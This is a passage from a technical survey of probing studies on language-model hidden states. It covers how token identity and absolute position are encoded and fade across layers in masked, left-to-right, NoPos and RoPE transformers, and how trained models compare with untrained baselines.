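An estimate of mutual information gave very similar curves. The estimate came from grouping 5 million hidden states into 10,000 clusters and measuring how much the cluster revealed about the token. The patterns also held for a second language pair, for training sets of 2.5 to 38 million sentence pairs, and for different random initialisations.

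The requirements in the middle column explain most of this. In a left-to-right model, the last hidden state for "the" is used to predict what follows "the". The token's identity matters only as far as it helps with that prediction, or with the hidden states of later tokens that attend to it. A translation encoder doesn't predict anything from its individual hidden states. The decoder uses them to translate the exact word, so losing the word's identity would make the translation worse.

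The masked model has a more complicated task. During training, the experimenters selected 15 percent of the tokens for prediction. They replaced 80 percent of these with a mask symbol and 10 percent with a random token, and left the remaining 10 percent unchanged. The model must predict the original token from the hidden state at each selected position. Since the visible token may be wrong, the model does better if it first gathers evidence from the context and then predicts the original. Voita and colleagues call these two phases context encoding and token reconstruction.

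When a masked model reads unaltered text, the input token and the token it should predict are the same, so the recovery of token identity near the top could mean either that the model kept the input or that it predicted the output. To separate these explanations, the study examined only positions where a random token had replaced the original. There, information about the replacement fell with depth, while information about the original rose. Because the original never appeared at that position, the model must have inferred it from the surrounding words. A high identity score near the output of a masked model is therefore weak evidence that the input token survived to that depth.

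Brunner and colleagues found only a gradual decline in BERT, without the same recovery, although BERT is also a masked model. They compared hidden states with input vectors, whereas Voita and colleagues compared them with other hidden states at the same layer. If all occurrences of a word move together, they can move away from the input vector and still remain each other's neighbours. BERT was also trained to judge whether one sentence follows another, and Brunner and colleagues suspect that this task altered its last layers.

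The neighbour test is strict in that it weights every coordinate equally, while a fitted probe can discount those that vary with context. The decline in the left-to-right model shows that token identity stops dominating the distances between hidden states, but a fitted probe might still recover much of it.

### Neurons that remove the current token

Token identity can become harder to read because other terms in the residual stream outweigh the token's embedding, or because a layer adds a vector that partly cancels it. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) reports such cancellation in OPT, a family of left-to-right models from Meta.

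One can write the output of a feed-forward block, apart from a constant, as a sum over its neurons:

FFN(m) = Σ a_k u_k

Here a_k is the activation of neuron k, which depends on the input, and u_k is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. Many neurons in the early layers of OPT act as token detectors, meaning they fire only for one token or a small group of tokens. Multiplying u_k by the model's output matrix shows which next tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. These neurons promoted plausible continuations, as one would expect, and also suppressed the tokens that had triggered them.

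Suppose that a neuron fires for token t with activation a. Its effect on the dot product of the hidden state with e_t is

e_t · (m + a u) = e_t · m + a (e_t · u)

If e_t · m is 1, a is 2 and e_t · u is −0.3, the dot product falls from 1 to 0.4, so a probe that uses the token's embedding e_t as its weight vector would give t a much lower score.

OPT uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and output scores, so any part of e_t that remains in the final hidden state raises the score for predicting t again. Text seldom repeats a token immediately, so removing e_t should improve the prediction. In a masked model that shares its matrices in this way, the leftover embedding would instead raise the score of the correct token at every unaltered position.

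Removing the component along e_t still doesn't erase every trace of the token. The neuron fires for only a few tokens, so the vector u_k that it adds is a clue to which token was there. A fitted probe could learn to use that clue, but a lookup against the original embeddings could not.

### Erasure at the ends of words and names

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on two left-to-right models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. The probes had to choose from each model's full vocabulary, 32,000 tokens for Llama-2-7b and 128,000 for Llama-3-8b, which is much harder than picking a token out of its own sentence. At each layer, separate probes predicted the current token, each of the three tokens before it, and the next token.

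Each probe's training set contained 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. This gave an average of 13 examples per vocabulary entry for Llama-2 and about 3 for Llama-3, so more data might well have improved the scores. The differences between layers and between kinds of token are therefore more informative than the absolute accuracies.

On unseen text from the Pile, accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually with depth in Llama-2, while accuracy for the next token rose, as in the left-to-right model of Voita and colleagues. Feucht and colleagues also tested the probes on short factual statements such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica", keeping only the 5,063 that Llama-2 completed correctly. At the last token of the subject's name, accuracy for the current and preceding tokens collapsed within the early layers. It did not collapse at other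 tokens, so in "Star Wars" the effect would appear at "Wars" but not at "Star".

The same thing happened in Wikipedia articles, at the ends of names and of ordinary words that the tokenizer splits. Llama-2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means much alone. The sample contained 80,606 such words for Llama-2, and Llama-3 gave similar results. But when the subject of a factual statement was a single token, the probes still recovered the token before it almost every time. The collapse therefore seems to happen because several tokens are joined into one unit, not because they are the subject of a sentence.

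Feucht and colleagues suggest that the early layers combine the pieces of a word or name into a representation of the whole, overwriting the pieces in the process. This is plausible and would explain why the last token is affected most, since under a causal mask it is the first position where all the pieces are available. They also considered whether the probes had seen too few names in training, but sequences from names and from other text were about equally rare in the training data, and the first and middle tokens of the same names did not show the collapse.

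These checks don't rule out that the model stores the identity of word-final tokens in a different format. The probes learned one set of weights for all tokens, so they would fail if the model encoded the last token of a word along other directions. Training a probe only on word-final tokens would test this. "Erasure" also overstates the evidence, because the hidden state almost surely still determines the token, according to the injectivity result. The experiment found only that a linear probe trained on all tokens can no longer recover it.

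Feucht and colleagues used the effect to score token sequences and find the ones that a model treats as words. They measured how far the probability of each correct answer fell between layers 1 and 9. The score increased with falls for tokens inside the sequence and decreased with falls for tokens before it. Splitting 500 Wikipedia articles into the highest-scoring sequences produced 1,808 candidates for Llama-2, including "Mediterranean" and "North Dakota". About 45 percent were complete multi-token words or names, but the method found fewer than 2 percent of those in the articles, partly because it kept only sequences that appeared more than once. For Llama-3, only 5 percent of the candidates were words or names, and many others were longer phrases such as "gold medalists". The effect is clear on average, but the score does not reliably show whether a model treats a particular sequence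 as a unit.

### Words instead of tokens, in 25 models

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) compares far more models, 25 in all, from BERT to Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The ACL conference published it in July 2026, but the newest models date from 2024, so none has the mixed positional schemes of more recent designs.

Li and Subramani's probes predicted a word's lexeme, or base form, rather than its token. The probe must give "walk" and "walked" the same label because they share a lexeme, even though their token identities usually differ. When a word had several tokens, Li and Subramani used the hidden state of the last one. To identify "northeastern" in Llama-2, a probe would need to recover the whole word from the hidden state at "astern". Feucht and colleagues found that the separate tokens are hardest to read at that position. Lexeme probes could therefore score higher at the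 same position where token-identity probes score lower.

The table gives the accuracy of their linear probes on English text at five relative depths.

| Model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| GPT-2-XL | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
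| Llama-3-8B | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

In Li and Subramani's summary, lexical identity is prominent early and weakens with depth. That fits BERT, DeBERTa (a later relative of BERT), GPT-2 and Pythia well. The newer left-to-right models in the lower half of the table are less regular. Scores for Gemma, OLMo and Qwen reach a low point halfway through the layers, partly recover by three-quarters depth, and fall again at the end. Llama's score changes little between one-quarter and three-quarters depth. The OLMo and Qwen scores also rise over the first quarter, perhaps because attention has to bring in the earlier pieces of a split word before the word can be identified from its last piece.

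The cause of the dip is unclear. It does not consistently coincide with the few coordinates with very large values that Li and Subramani found dominating the middle layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5. GPT-2 and Pythia decline without a dip, while Gemma and OLMo have the dip without those large values.

They also write that lexical identity becomes increasingly nonlinear in deeper layers. If lexical identity had only changed to a nonlinear form, an MLP should stay accurate while the linear probe loses accuracy. Their MLP scored slightly higher at most depths, but its accuracy curve had a similar shape. This doesn't settle the question either, because their MLP had to choose among a large number of lexemes using only the information about the word that passed through its 64 hidden units, a bottleneck the linear probe didn't have. A wider MLP would be a fairer test.

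For comparison, linear probes for inflection, such as singular against plural or past against present, stayed above 0.89 at all five depths in every English model. Li and Subramani acknowledge that a difference in difficulty could explain part of the gap between inflection and lexeme accuracy. There are far fewer inflectional categories than lexemes, and most of the lexeme errors fell on rare words, so the gap alone does not show that the models keep grammar and discard words. Lexeme accuracy fell most in Turkish, from about 0.95 to 0.25 on average, and Turkish has an especially large number of rare word forms.

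They also probed the attention outputs separately from the residual stream. In the middle layers, lexeme accuracy was roughly 0.2 to 0.4 on the attention outputs and 0.6 to 0.9 on the residual stream. This difference would be expected if the stream carries much of the word's identity forward from the embedding and attention mostly adds information about the context. However, the comparison probably understates what attention carries, because they averaged the outputs of all the heads in a layer, and signals from different heads can cancel.

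Finally, they applied the same probes to checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In both models, lexeme accuracy was higher at early checkpoints than at later ones. Zhang and Bowman similarly found that probes recovered word identity more accurately from untrained recurrent networks than from trained ones. Voita and colleagues suggest that this is because nothing makes an untrained network discard its input, whereas training leads a network to replace information it no longer needs with information that helps its predictions.

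## What probes recover about position

The first hidden state contains a token's identity in every transformer, but it contains the token's position only if the model adds position vectors to the embeddings. In other models, position information has to come from the layers. Probes recover much of this information from left-to-right models, even from some that receive no position signal. Their position estimates are most precise for tokens near the start of the text. Position, like token identity, becomes harder to recover in layers near the output.

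### Models with no position signal

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained left-to-right models that differed only in their position signal: learned vectors, sinusoidal vectors, ALiBi or nothing. The largest had 24 layers and 1.3 billion parameters and processed sequences of 1,024 tokens from the Pile. The table gives their perplexity on unseen text. A perplexity of 13 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

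| Position signal | Pile, 125M parameters | Pile, 1.3B | WikiText-103, 247M | Masked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (NoPos) | 22.15 | 13.10 | 20.97 | 147.18 |
| Learned vectors | 22.04 | 13.05 | 20.42 | 4.06 |
| Sinusoidal vectors | 21.49 | 12.93 | 20.16 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi | 19.94 | 12.51 | 19.71 | 4.00 |

At 1.3 billion parameters, the NoPos model needed only 0.006 more bits per token than the model with learned vectors, and 0.07 more than the one with ALiBi. But it was slightly worse in every comparison, and its gap to ALiBi grew from 0.33 points on sequences of 256 tokens to 0.81 on sequences of 2,048.

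The comparison doesn't include RoPE, which most current models use. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) gives one reason to expect different results with RoPE. It proves that a RoPE head can weight tokens unevenly by position even when their hidden states are identical, whereas a head with no position signal must weight them equally.

Haviv and colleagues then probed the 1.3-billion-parameter models. For each layer, they trained a separate probe to predict a token's position, out of 1,024, from its hidden state after that layer. Each probe was a two-layer ReLU network trained on 10,000 batches of 64,000 tokens. They scored the probes by the mean absolute distance between the predicted and true positions. If all 1,024 positions are equally common, random guessing gives an average error of about 341 places, and always guessing the midpoint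 gives 256.

At the first layer, the probe on the NoPos model did no better than a random baseline. Within four layers, it recovered position more accurately than the probe on the ALiBi model, and by the middle layer it did about as well as the probe on the model with learned vectors. In the final layers, position became much harder to recover from all the models. The best NoPos probe was precise near the start of a sequence and became less precise further on.

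Haviv and colleagues conjecture that the causal mask lets the model estimate how many tokens come before the current one. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that a single layer can do this exactly if the input begins with a start-of-text marker. With suitable weights, the first layer can write each token's absolute position into its hidden state without any positional encoding. One simple construction starts with a head that attends equally to the current token and all earlier ones, with a value of 1 for the marker and 0 for every other token, so its output at position i is 1/i.

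Such a mechanism would also explain why neighboring positions are harder to tell apart later in the sequence. The head's output falls by 0.009 between positions 10 and 11, but by only 0.000004 between positions 500 and 501, over 2,000 times less. A small disturbance from the content of the tokens is enough to hide the second difference.

If 1/i were the only trace of position in the hidden state, a linear regression over 1,024 positions would explain only about 6 percent of the variance in position (R² ≈ 0.06), but a ReLU network can learn to undo the reciprocal. Haviv and colleagues therefore showed that a small nonlinear probe can recover position, and a linear one might have done much worse. They also didn't probe an untrained network. Causal attention gives even a network with random weights some position information, so their scores don't show how much of that information came from training.

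The masked models support the conjecture about the causal mask. They are based on RoBERTa, were trained on sequences of 128 tokens, and attend in both directions. Without a position signal, such a model has to predict each masked token from an unordered collection of the surrounding tokens. Its perplexity stayed at 147, while the three versions with a position signal reached about 4.

### The curve of GPT-2's position vectors

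GPT-2 adds one of 1,024 learned position vectors to each token embedding. Although no formula determines these vectors, they lie along a curve that winds around an axis like a spring, according to *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*. It is still unclear why training produces this shape.

Linear regression works well only if position rises steadily along some direction. A helix has such a direction along its axis, but not in its windings. If the position vectors were instead spaced evenly around a single circle, there would be no such direction, and the best linear regression would have an R² of 6/π², or about 0.61, even without interference from token embeddings. A linear classifier could still identify every position by using the position vectors as its weights, as in the earlier worked example, because they all have the same length.

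GPT-2's vectors come close to having equal lengths. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, measured them in three sizes of the model and found only moderate variation after the first 100 positions. Gibson suggests that this is useful to the network. If every position vector has length C and is orthogonal to the token embeddings, then

|e_t + p_i| = √(|e_t|² + C²)

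This doesn't depend on i, so layer normalisation scales a token's embedding by the same factor wherever the token stands.

Gibson also found that the token embeddings are almost orthogonal to the position vectors. The highest cosine similarity was 0.15, for an anomalous vocabulary entry. The interference term p_j · e_t from the worked example is therefore small, so a linear classifier's position predictions from GPT-2's first hidden state should rarely be far off, though it may confuse some neighbouring positions.

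### Neurons that fire within ranges of positions

A curve also lets one neuron detect a range of positions. A neuron in a feed-forward block fires when a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates passes a threshold. When the position vectors lie on a curve, this sum can peak in the middle of the text, so the neuron can fire only near that peak. If they lay on a straight line, the sum could only rise or only fall with position, and the neuron could fire only before or only after some point.

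Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found neurons of both kinds in OPT, which adds learned position vectors to its embeddings. They ran the models on full-length sequences of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and program code, and recorded whether each neuron fired. Let f_p be the share of sequences in which a neuron fires at position p, and f its overall firing rate. The mutual information between firing and position is

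I = (1/T) Σ [f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f))]

where T is 2,048 and the sum runs over all positions. A neuron that fires equally often everywhere scores zero. They classed neurons that scored above 0.05 as positional.

Some neurons fire if and only if the position falls within certain ranges, whatever the text. In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model, ten neurons have nearly the same pattern of ranges, each shifted by a different amount. Together they cover all positions, and none is redundant. When one fires, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, so a linear probe on the stream could combine the ten signals to locate the token.

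These repeating patterns were the most common type in models below 6.7 billion parameters and absent from the larger ones, whose positional neurons follow broader patterns. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis take this to mean that smaller models encode absolute position more accurately. This evidence is indirect, because a larger model could spread the same information over many neurons that each depend only weakly on position. A probe on the residual stream at each model size would be a better test.

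They also trained 125-million-parameter models with and without position vectors. The NoPos model developed strongly positional neurons, including some that fire only before or only after a certain point, but none with the repeating pattern. This agrees with the blurred predictions that Haviv and colleagues obtained from their much larger NoPos model. In the 125-million-parameter model with position vectors, the repeating patterns were present after 300,000 training batches but not after 50,000 or 150,000.

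### Position fades towards the output

Voita and colleagues also used nearest neighbours to measure how strongly position shapes the hidden states in the three models they had trained with different objectives. For each occurrence of their 100 words, they found the five nearest hidden states and averaged the differences between its position in its sentence and the neighbours' positions in theirs. If position strongly shapes the hidden states, the average difference should be small.

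The distance in position between neighbouring representations grew with depth, and more so in the left-to-right and masked models than in the translation encoder. In the encoder's last layer, occurrences of "it" were still visibly arranged by position. A translation decoder needs information about the sentence's word order, whereas a language model's top hidden state only has to predict one token. As with token identity, a fitted probe might still recover position after position no longer affects which representations are neighbours.

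However, fitted probes show a similar decline. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) trained six-layer masked models that attend in both directions. They fitted linear regressions to predict each token's position in texts of 512 tokens, using 400 documents for training and 100 for testing. The table gives the R² after each layer.

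| Position signal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Learned bias for each range of distances | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| RoPE | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Always guessing the midpoint of a 512-token text gives a root-mean-square error of 148 places. An R² of 0.99 lowers that to about 15 places, an R² of 0.82 to 63, and an R² of 0.24 only to 129. (Lequeu and colleagues also give 0.34 for the last layer of the model with learned vectors, which would still be a steep fall.)

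They traced this fall to the training objective, using a model that reserves 48 coordinates for absolute position and 720 for everything else. One version predicted masked tokens from the 720 coordinates alone, and the other used all 768. Position was about equally readable in both versions up to the fifth layer, but at the sixth it became significantly less readable only in the version that used all the coordinates. The first version received no training signal for its position coordinates in the last layer, so training could not have caused that layer to discard them. This result supports the view that training a model to predict tokens causes its last layer to discard position.

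### Models with rotary embeddings

RoPE had the lowest scores at every layer in that comparison. Its best R², 0.32, corresponds to an error of 122 places. Low scores are expected from the architecture, because RoPE adds nothing to the hidden state and a bidirectional model has no causal mask to let it count preceding tokens. The little position information that remains may come from the ends of the text, where a token has few neighbours on one side.

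Position *within a sentence* was much easier to recover from the same RoPE model. Lequeu and colleagues scored each token from 0 at the start of its segment to 1 at the end, with segments ending at final punctuation or a line break. A linear regression on the RoPE model reached an R² of about 0.7 from the second layer to the fifth, close to the result for the model with learned vectors. In the model with separate coordinates, all of this information was in the 720 coordinates that don't hold absolute position, so the network probably infers it from words and punctuation. A claim that a RoPE model encodes position should therefore specify where the count starts.

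The causal mask in left-to-right RoPE models makes their attention depend on absolute position. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) studied Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral on passages of 256 tokens in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* For each attention head, they first predicted the score s_ij between positions i and j from the distance i − j alone, allowing a separate value for every distance. They then added i and j as predictors and recorded the increase in R². If the scores depended only on content and relative distance, adding i and j should not systematically increase R².

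The average increase was only 0.014 to 0.018, but it was concentrated at the start of the text. It was 0.25 to 0.31 for query tokens in the first five positions and about 0.01 for those between positions 50 and 100. In Llama, the increase was about the same on random tokens as on natural text, so the wording of the passages can't explain it.

Running the models without their causal mask reduced the average increase to between 9 and 35 percent of its original size. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the part that disappeared to the mask and the rest to position information in the residual stream. This division is only approximate, since the models were never trained without a mask. The two parts also overlap, because attention scores are computed before the softmax and the mask can affect them only through hidden states that earlier layers have already changed. Either way, the hidden states of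 these models must contain some absolute position information.

Ruscio and colleagues also removed the direction in Llama-3.2-1B's residual stream that best predicted position. The dependence of attention scores on absolute position fell by only 3 percent, compared with 17 percent when they switched off 52 randomly chosen heads. A linear probe can evidently find one direction that predicts position even though many other directions also matter to attention.

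*Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) reports that some individual coordinates of the hidden state rise or fall steadily with position. Its experiments suggest that these coordinates depend mainly on the causal mask and not on the position embeddings. A linear regression could estimate position directly from one such coordinate. But the study searched for coordinates with this property, so it shows that they exist without showing how precisely they can be used to estimate a token's position.

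*Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) tested the effect of combining additive position vectors with RoPE. At each layer, it measured how much accuracy dropped after removing either the original position vector p_i or a random vector of the same length. In a model with only additive vectors, removing p_i consistently reduced accuracy more than removing a random vector. When the model also used RoPE, this difference disappeared after layer 2. The paper concludes that RoPE suppresses position directions in the hidden states. But the later layers may instead keep position along directions other than p_i, which this test would miss and a fitted probe might find.

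None of these experiments is directly comparable to the probes of Haviv and colleagues, which covered every layer of a large left-to-right model. Lequeu and colleagues studied small, bidirectional RoPE encoders, and the work on larger models examined attention scores or single coordinates. It is therefore still uncertain how accurately a probe can recover absolute position from the middle layers of a large RoPE model.

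### Models that use RoPE in some layers only

Many recent models use RoPE in local attention layers and no position signal in global ones. Dawes and colleagues cite one earlier study of such models, by Puvvada and colleagues (2025), and report its main finding as that the global layers don't encode absolute position. This is surprising given the results for NoPos models, since the global layers also have a causal mask. One possible explanation is that the local layers already supply enough information about word order, so learning to count preceding tokens would do little to reduce the training loss.

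The finding doesn't rule out that hidden states encode *relative* position. A local layer mixes each token with its neighbours, which makes nearby hidden states similar. A later layer could use this similarity to estimate the distance between two tokens without information about either token's absolute position. A probe that predicts a token's index from one hidden state can't detect this. Testing for it would require a probe that takes two hidden states and predicts the distance between them.

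*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) probes for another kind of position, an item's place in a list. It covers three 30-layer models, one with RoPE throughout and two with sliding-window layers. Each prompt contains 20 statements that an object is in a lettered box. A linear classifier takes the hidden state at the box's letter, halfway through the network, and predicts which of the 20 statements the letter belongs to. Chance accuracy is 5 percent. The objects change places at random between prompts, so the probe can't use the object to predict the place.

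However, all the prompts follow the same template. If every object were a single token, an object's place in the list would determine its token index exactly, and a probe could predict the place perfectly by reading only the index. With filler text of varying length between the statements, place in the list would no longer determine the index.

### Counting characters in a line

Tracking position helps a model predict where lines will end in text with a fixed line width. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for this ability in open models, following an earlier Anthropic study. They took 1,000 web documents without line breaks, wrapped them at 150 characters, and fitted a linear regression at each layer to predict how many characters separate a token from the last line break.

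| Model | Layers | Best layer | R² at best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 11 | 0.868 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 5 | 0.852 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 5 | 0.791 |
| Pythia-160m | 12 | 3 | 0.744 |
| Pythia-410m | 24 | 6 | 0.724 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 18 | 0.491 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 6 | 0.363 |

Sinii and Balagansky conclude that the signal usually peaks in the middle layers, whereas in Anthropic's study it peaked very early. In the seven models they tested, it never peaked in the first two layers, but it peaked near the halfway point only in Gemma-3 and GPT-2. In the other five, the best layer lies within roughly the first quarter of the network.

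GPT-2 has the lowest score even though it is the only model in the table that adds position vectors to its embeddings. Knowing a token's index doesn't help much with this task, because the model has to add up token lengths, which vary, and start again at every line break. GPT-2's four sizes also put a line break in the right place only 12 to 20 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for Pythia-410m, which is much smaller than the largest GPT-2. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data and its formatting matter more than model size.

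In the better models, the average hidden states for different character counts again lie along a curve. In Llama's fifth layer, three directions account for 97 percent of the variance among these averages. Sinii and Balagansky also examined the hidden states of three models with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a hidden state into a small number of active features. Many of these features respond most strongly around one character count and weaken on either side, much like OPT's range-detecting neurons. In each model, the peaks of the 20 most position-sensitive features cover almost the whole line.

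Because the regression fits a steady increase along one direction, it may underestimate what such a curve encodes. This could be true of Gemma-3-4B, whose R² is only 0.491 even though three directions capture 98 percent of the variance among its average states. The Gemma-3 models also predict line breaks correctly 64 to 75 percent of the time. A linear classifier with one class per character count would show whether the information is missing from Gemma-3's hidden states or just arranged in a way that a regression can't fit.

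## Comparing a trained network with an untrained one

A transformer with random weights already contains much of the information that identity and position probes look for. Its hidden states include the token's embedding, and its causal mask gives each position a different amount of text to average over. To find out what training contributed, an experimenter can use an untrained baseline, which means fitting the same kind of probe to an untrained network with the same architecture and comparing the scores layer by layer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that a score above guessing mixes structure the model computed with structure already in the input, so a comparison with guessing can't replace this baseline.

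### Setting up the baseline

The usual baseline redraws every weight from the distribution used to initialise training, which measures the effect of training as a whole. A narrower version keeps the trained embeddings and randomises only the layers, which isolates the effect of the trained layers. The choice matters for models such as GPT-2, whose trained position vectors lie along a curve, because randomising every weight destroys that curve.

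The experimenter must fit a new probe to each random network, since each one stores information along different directions. A single random network may also give an atypical result. In an experiment on sentiment, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* fitted probes to 100 random versions of BERT and compared the trained model with all of them.

### Word identity in untrained recurrent networks

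In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared trained LSTMs with an untrained one. LSTMs are recurrent networks that read a sentence word by word, updating a hidden state at each step. The trained LSTMs learned to predict the next word, translate, reproduce the input sentence (autoencoding) or predict a neighbouring sentence. The untrained LSTM had two layers, each reading the sentence in both directions, with weights drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. All probes were MLPs with one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

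In Zhang and Bowman's identity task, the probe had to name a *neighbouring* word from a single hidden state. For example, given the state for "NLP" in "I love NLP", it might have to name the word two places back, "I". The possible answers were about 1,000 words that occurred between 100 and 1,000 times in a collection of newspaper text. The untrained LSTMs did better than every trained one. Zhang and Bowman plot these scores but don't give the numbers, so the size of the gap is known only roughly. In both trained and untrained networks, the first layer was better for immediate neighbours and the second tended to be better for more distant ones, so this difference between layers comes from the architecture.

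They ran the identity task to explain why the untrained network had, surprisingly, scored almost as well as the trained ones on part-of-speech tagging. The table gives accuracy in percent for the first layer of the untrained LSTM and of a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences. The second column shows the accuracy of assigning each word its most common tag.

| Training data for the probe | Most common tag | Untrained | Trained | Difference |
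|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 | 5.5 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 |

With all the data, the probe can recover the neighbouring words from the untrained network and memorise which tags go with which combinations. With 1 percent of the data, it sees too few combinations to do this, and the untrained network does worse than the simple word-by-word guess. On a finer set of 1,327 grammatical tags, the gap between the trained and untrained networks grew from 7.6 points with all the data to 23.0 with 1 percent. The gap therefore depends heavily on how much data the probe gets, so a study that reports it for only one amount could make training look unimportant or essential.

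To explain why training makes neighbouring words harder to recover, Zhang and Bowman say only that untrained LSTMs preserve the contents of their inputs better. A likely reason is that training teaches a network to replace details of its input with whatever improves its predictions, while an untrained network has not learned to discard anything.

This would explain the language models' results, but it doesn't fully explain the autoencoders'. Autoencoders are trained to keep every word, and these reproduced sentences almost perfectly, with a perplexity between 1.0 and 1.2. In those with attention, the decoder could get each word from that word's own hidden state, so no state needed to hold information about neighbouring words. Without attention, all the information had to pass through the encoder's final state. Zhang and Bowman report that all the trained LSTMs did worse than the untrained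 ones, which suggests that training can also change how words are encoded in a way that makes them harder to decode with an MLP.

The same baseline is useful for current transformers. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched hidden states for individual coordinates that respond to coherent groups of tokens, using a score with a chance level of 0.5. Untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B scored 0.60 to 0.68, and the trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84. The paper attributes the untrained scores to similarities between the input embeddings, which pass through the random layers. In each model, more than a third of the trained score's margin above chance was present without training.

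### Position in an untrained transformer

In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) probed a transformer with random weights and no position signal. It had 12 layers, 12 attention heads and d = 768. Its inputs were sequences of 512 random vectors instead of token embeddings, so the probe had no text to memorise. The probe, a two-layer network with a ReLU nonlinearity, predicted position with a mean error below 128 places, the error from always guessing the midpoint. The probe's error fell further with depth.

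Their explanation is that later positions average over more vectors, which makes the average smaller. One can follow the size of a single coordinate through the first attention block, with every weight drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ:

1. Layer normalisation gives each coordinate of the input a variance of about 1.
2. Each coordinate of a value vector is a sum of d products of an input coordinate and a weight, so its variance is dσ².
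3. The attention scores are close to zero. With σ = 0.02, their variance is only 0.0079, so the head at position m gives all m tokens nearly equal weight. Averaging m independent value vectors divides the variance by m, leaving dσ²/m.
4. The output projection sums over d coordinates again and multiplies the variance by another dσ².

The variance of each coordinate of the attention output is therefore

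Var(o_m) = d²σ⁴/m

For d = 768 and σ = 0.02, d²σ⁴ is 0.094. The residual connection then adds the input vector, whose coordinates have variance σ² = 0.0004, for a total of

V(m) = σ² + d²σ⁴/m

A probe can estimate V(m) by averaging the squares of the 768 coordinates, which amounts to measuring the vector's length. If the coordinates were independent, the estimate would have a relative error of √(2/768), or about 5 percent. Dividing the error in V by the rate at which V changes with m converts it into places:

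error in m ≈ 0.051 × V(m) × m² / (d²σ⁴)

This gives about half a place at m = 10 (0.051 × 0.0098 × 100 / 0.094) and 27 places at m = 256.

These figures slightly understate the error because all the coordinates pass through the same two weight matrices. The product of these matrices stretches some directions much more than others, so a few directions account for a large share of the length. For square random matrices, this raises the relative error of the attention part to about √(6/768), or 9 percent. Chance overlap between the attention output and the input vector adds a little more error. The last column of the table includes both effects.

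| Position m | Variance of attention output | Total variance | Error, independent coordinates | Error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.094 | 0.095 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.0094 | 0.0098 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.00094 | 0.0013 | 7 | 10 |
| 256 | 0.00037 | 0.00077 | 27 | 33 |
| 512 | 0.00018 | 0.00058 | 83 | 91 |

In a sequence of 512 tokens, a probe that measured only this length would be off by roughly 30 places on average, so a single random attention block is enough to beat always guessing the midpoint by a wide margin. A bidirectional model averages over all L tokens at every position, so its variance is d²σ⁴/L everywhere and carries no information about position.

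### From random vectors to trained models

The error grows in a similar pattern to the blur that Haviv and colleagues found in a trained NoPos model. Chi and colleagues attribute that blur to the flattening of the 1/m curve. The widths of the error and the blur aren't comparable, though, because Haviv and colleagues probed a much larger, trained model on real text.

Chi and colleagues found more direct evidence in a 162-million-parameter NoPos model that they trained for 50,000 steps. In its first layer, attention was still nearly uniform and the variance still fell with position, much as in the random network, but higher layers no longer followed the formula. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* also gives a reason to expect such models to change slowly. At the start of training, the gradients that would make attention depend on position are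 far smaller in a NoPos model than in one with RoPE.

Real text weakens the signal because words repeat, a limitation that Chi and colleagues acknowledge. If f_v is the share of the first m tokens that are vocabulary entry v, uniform attention gives

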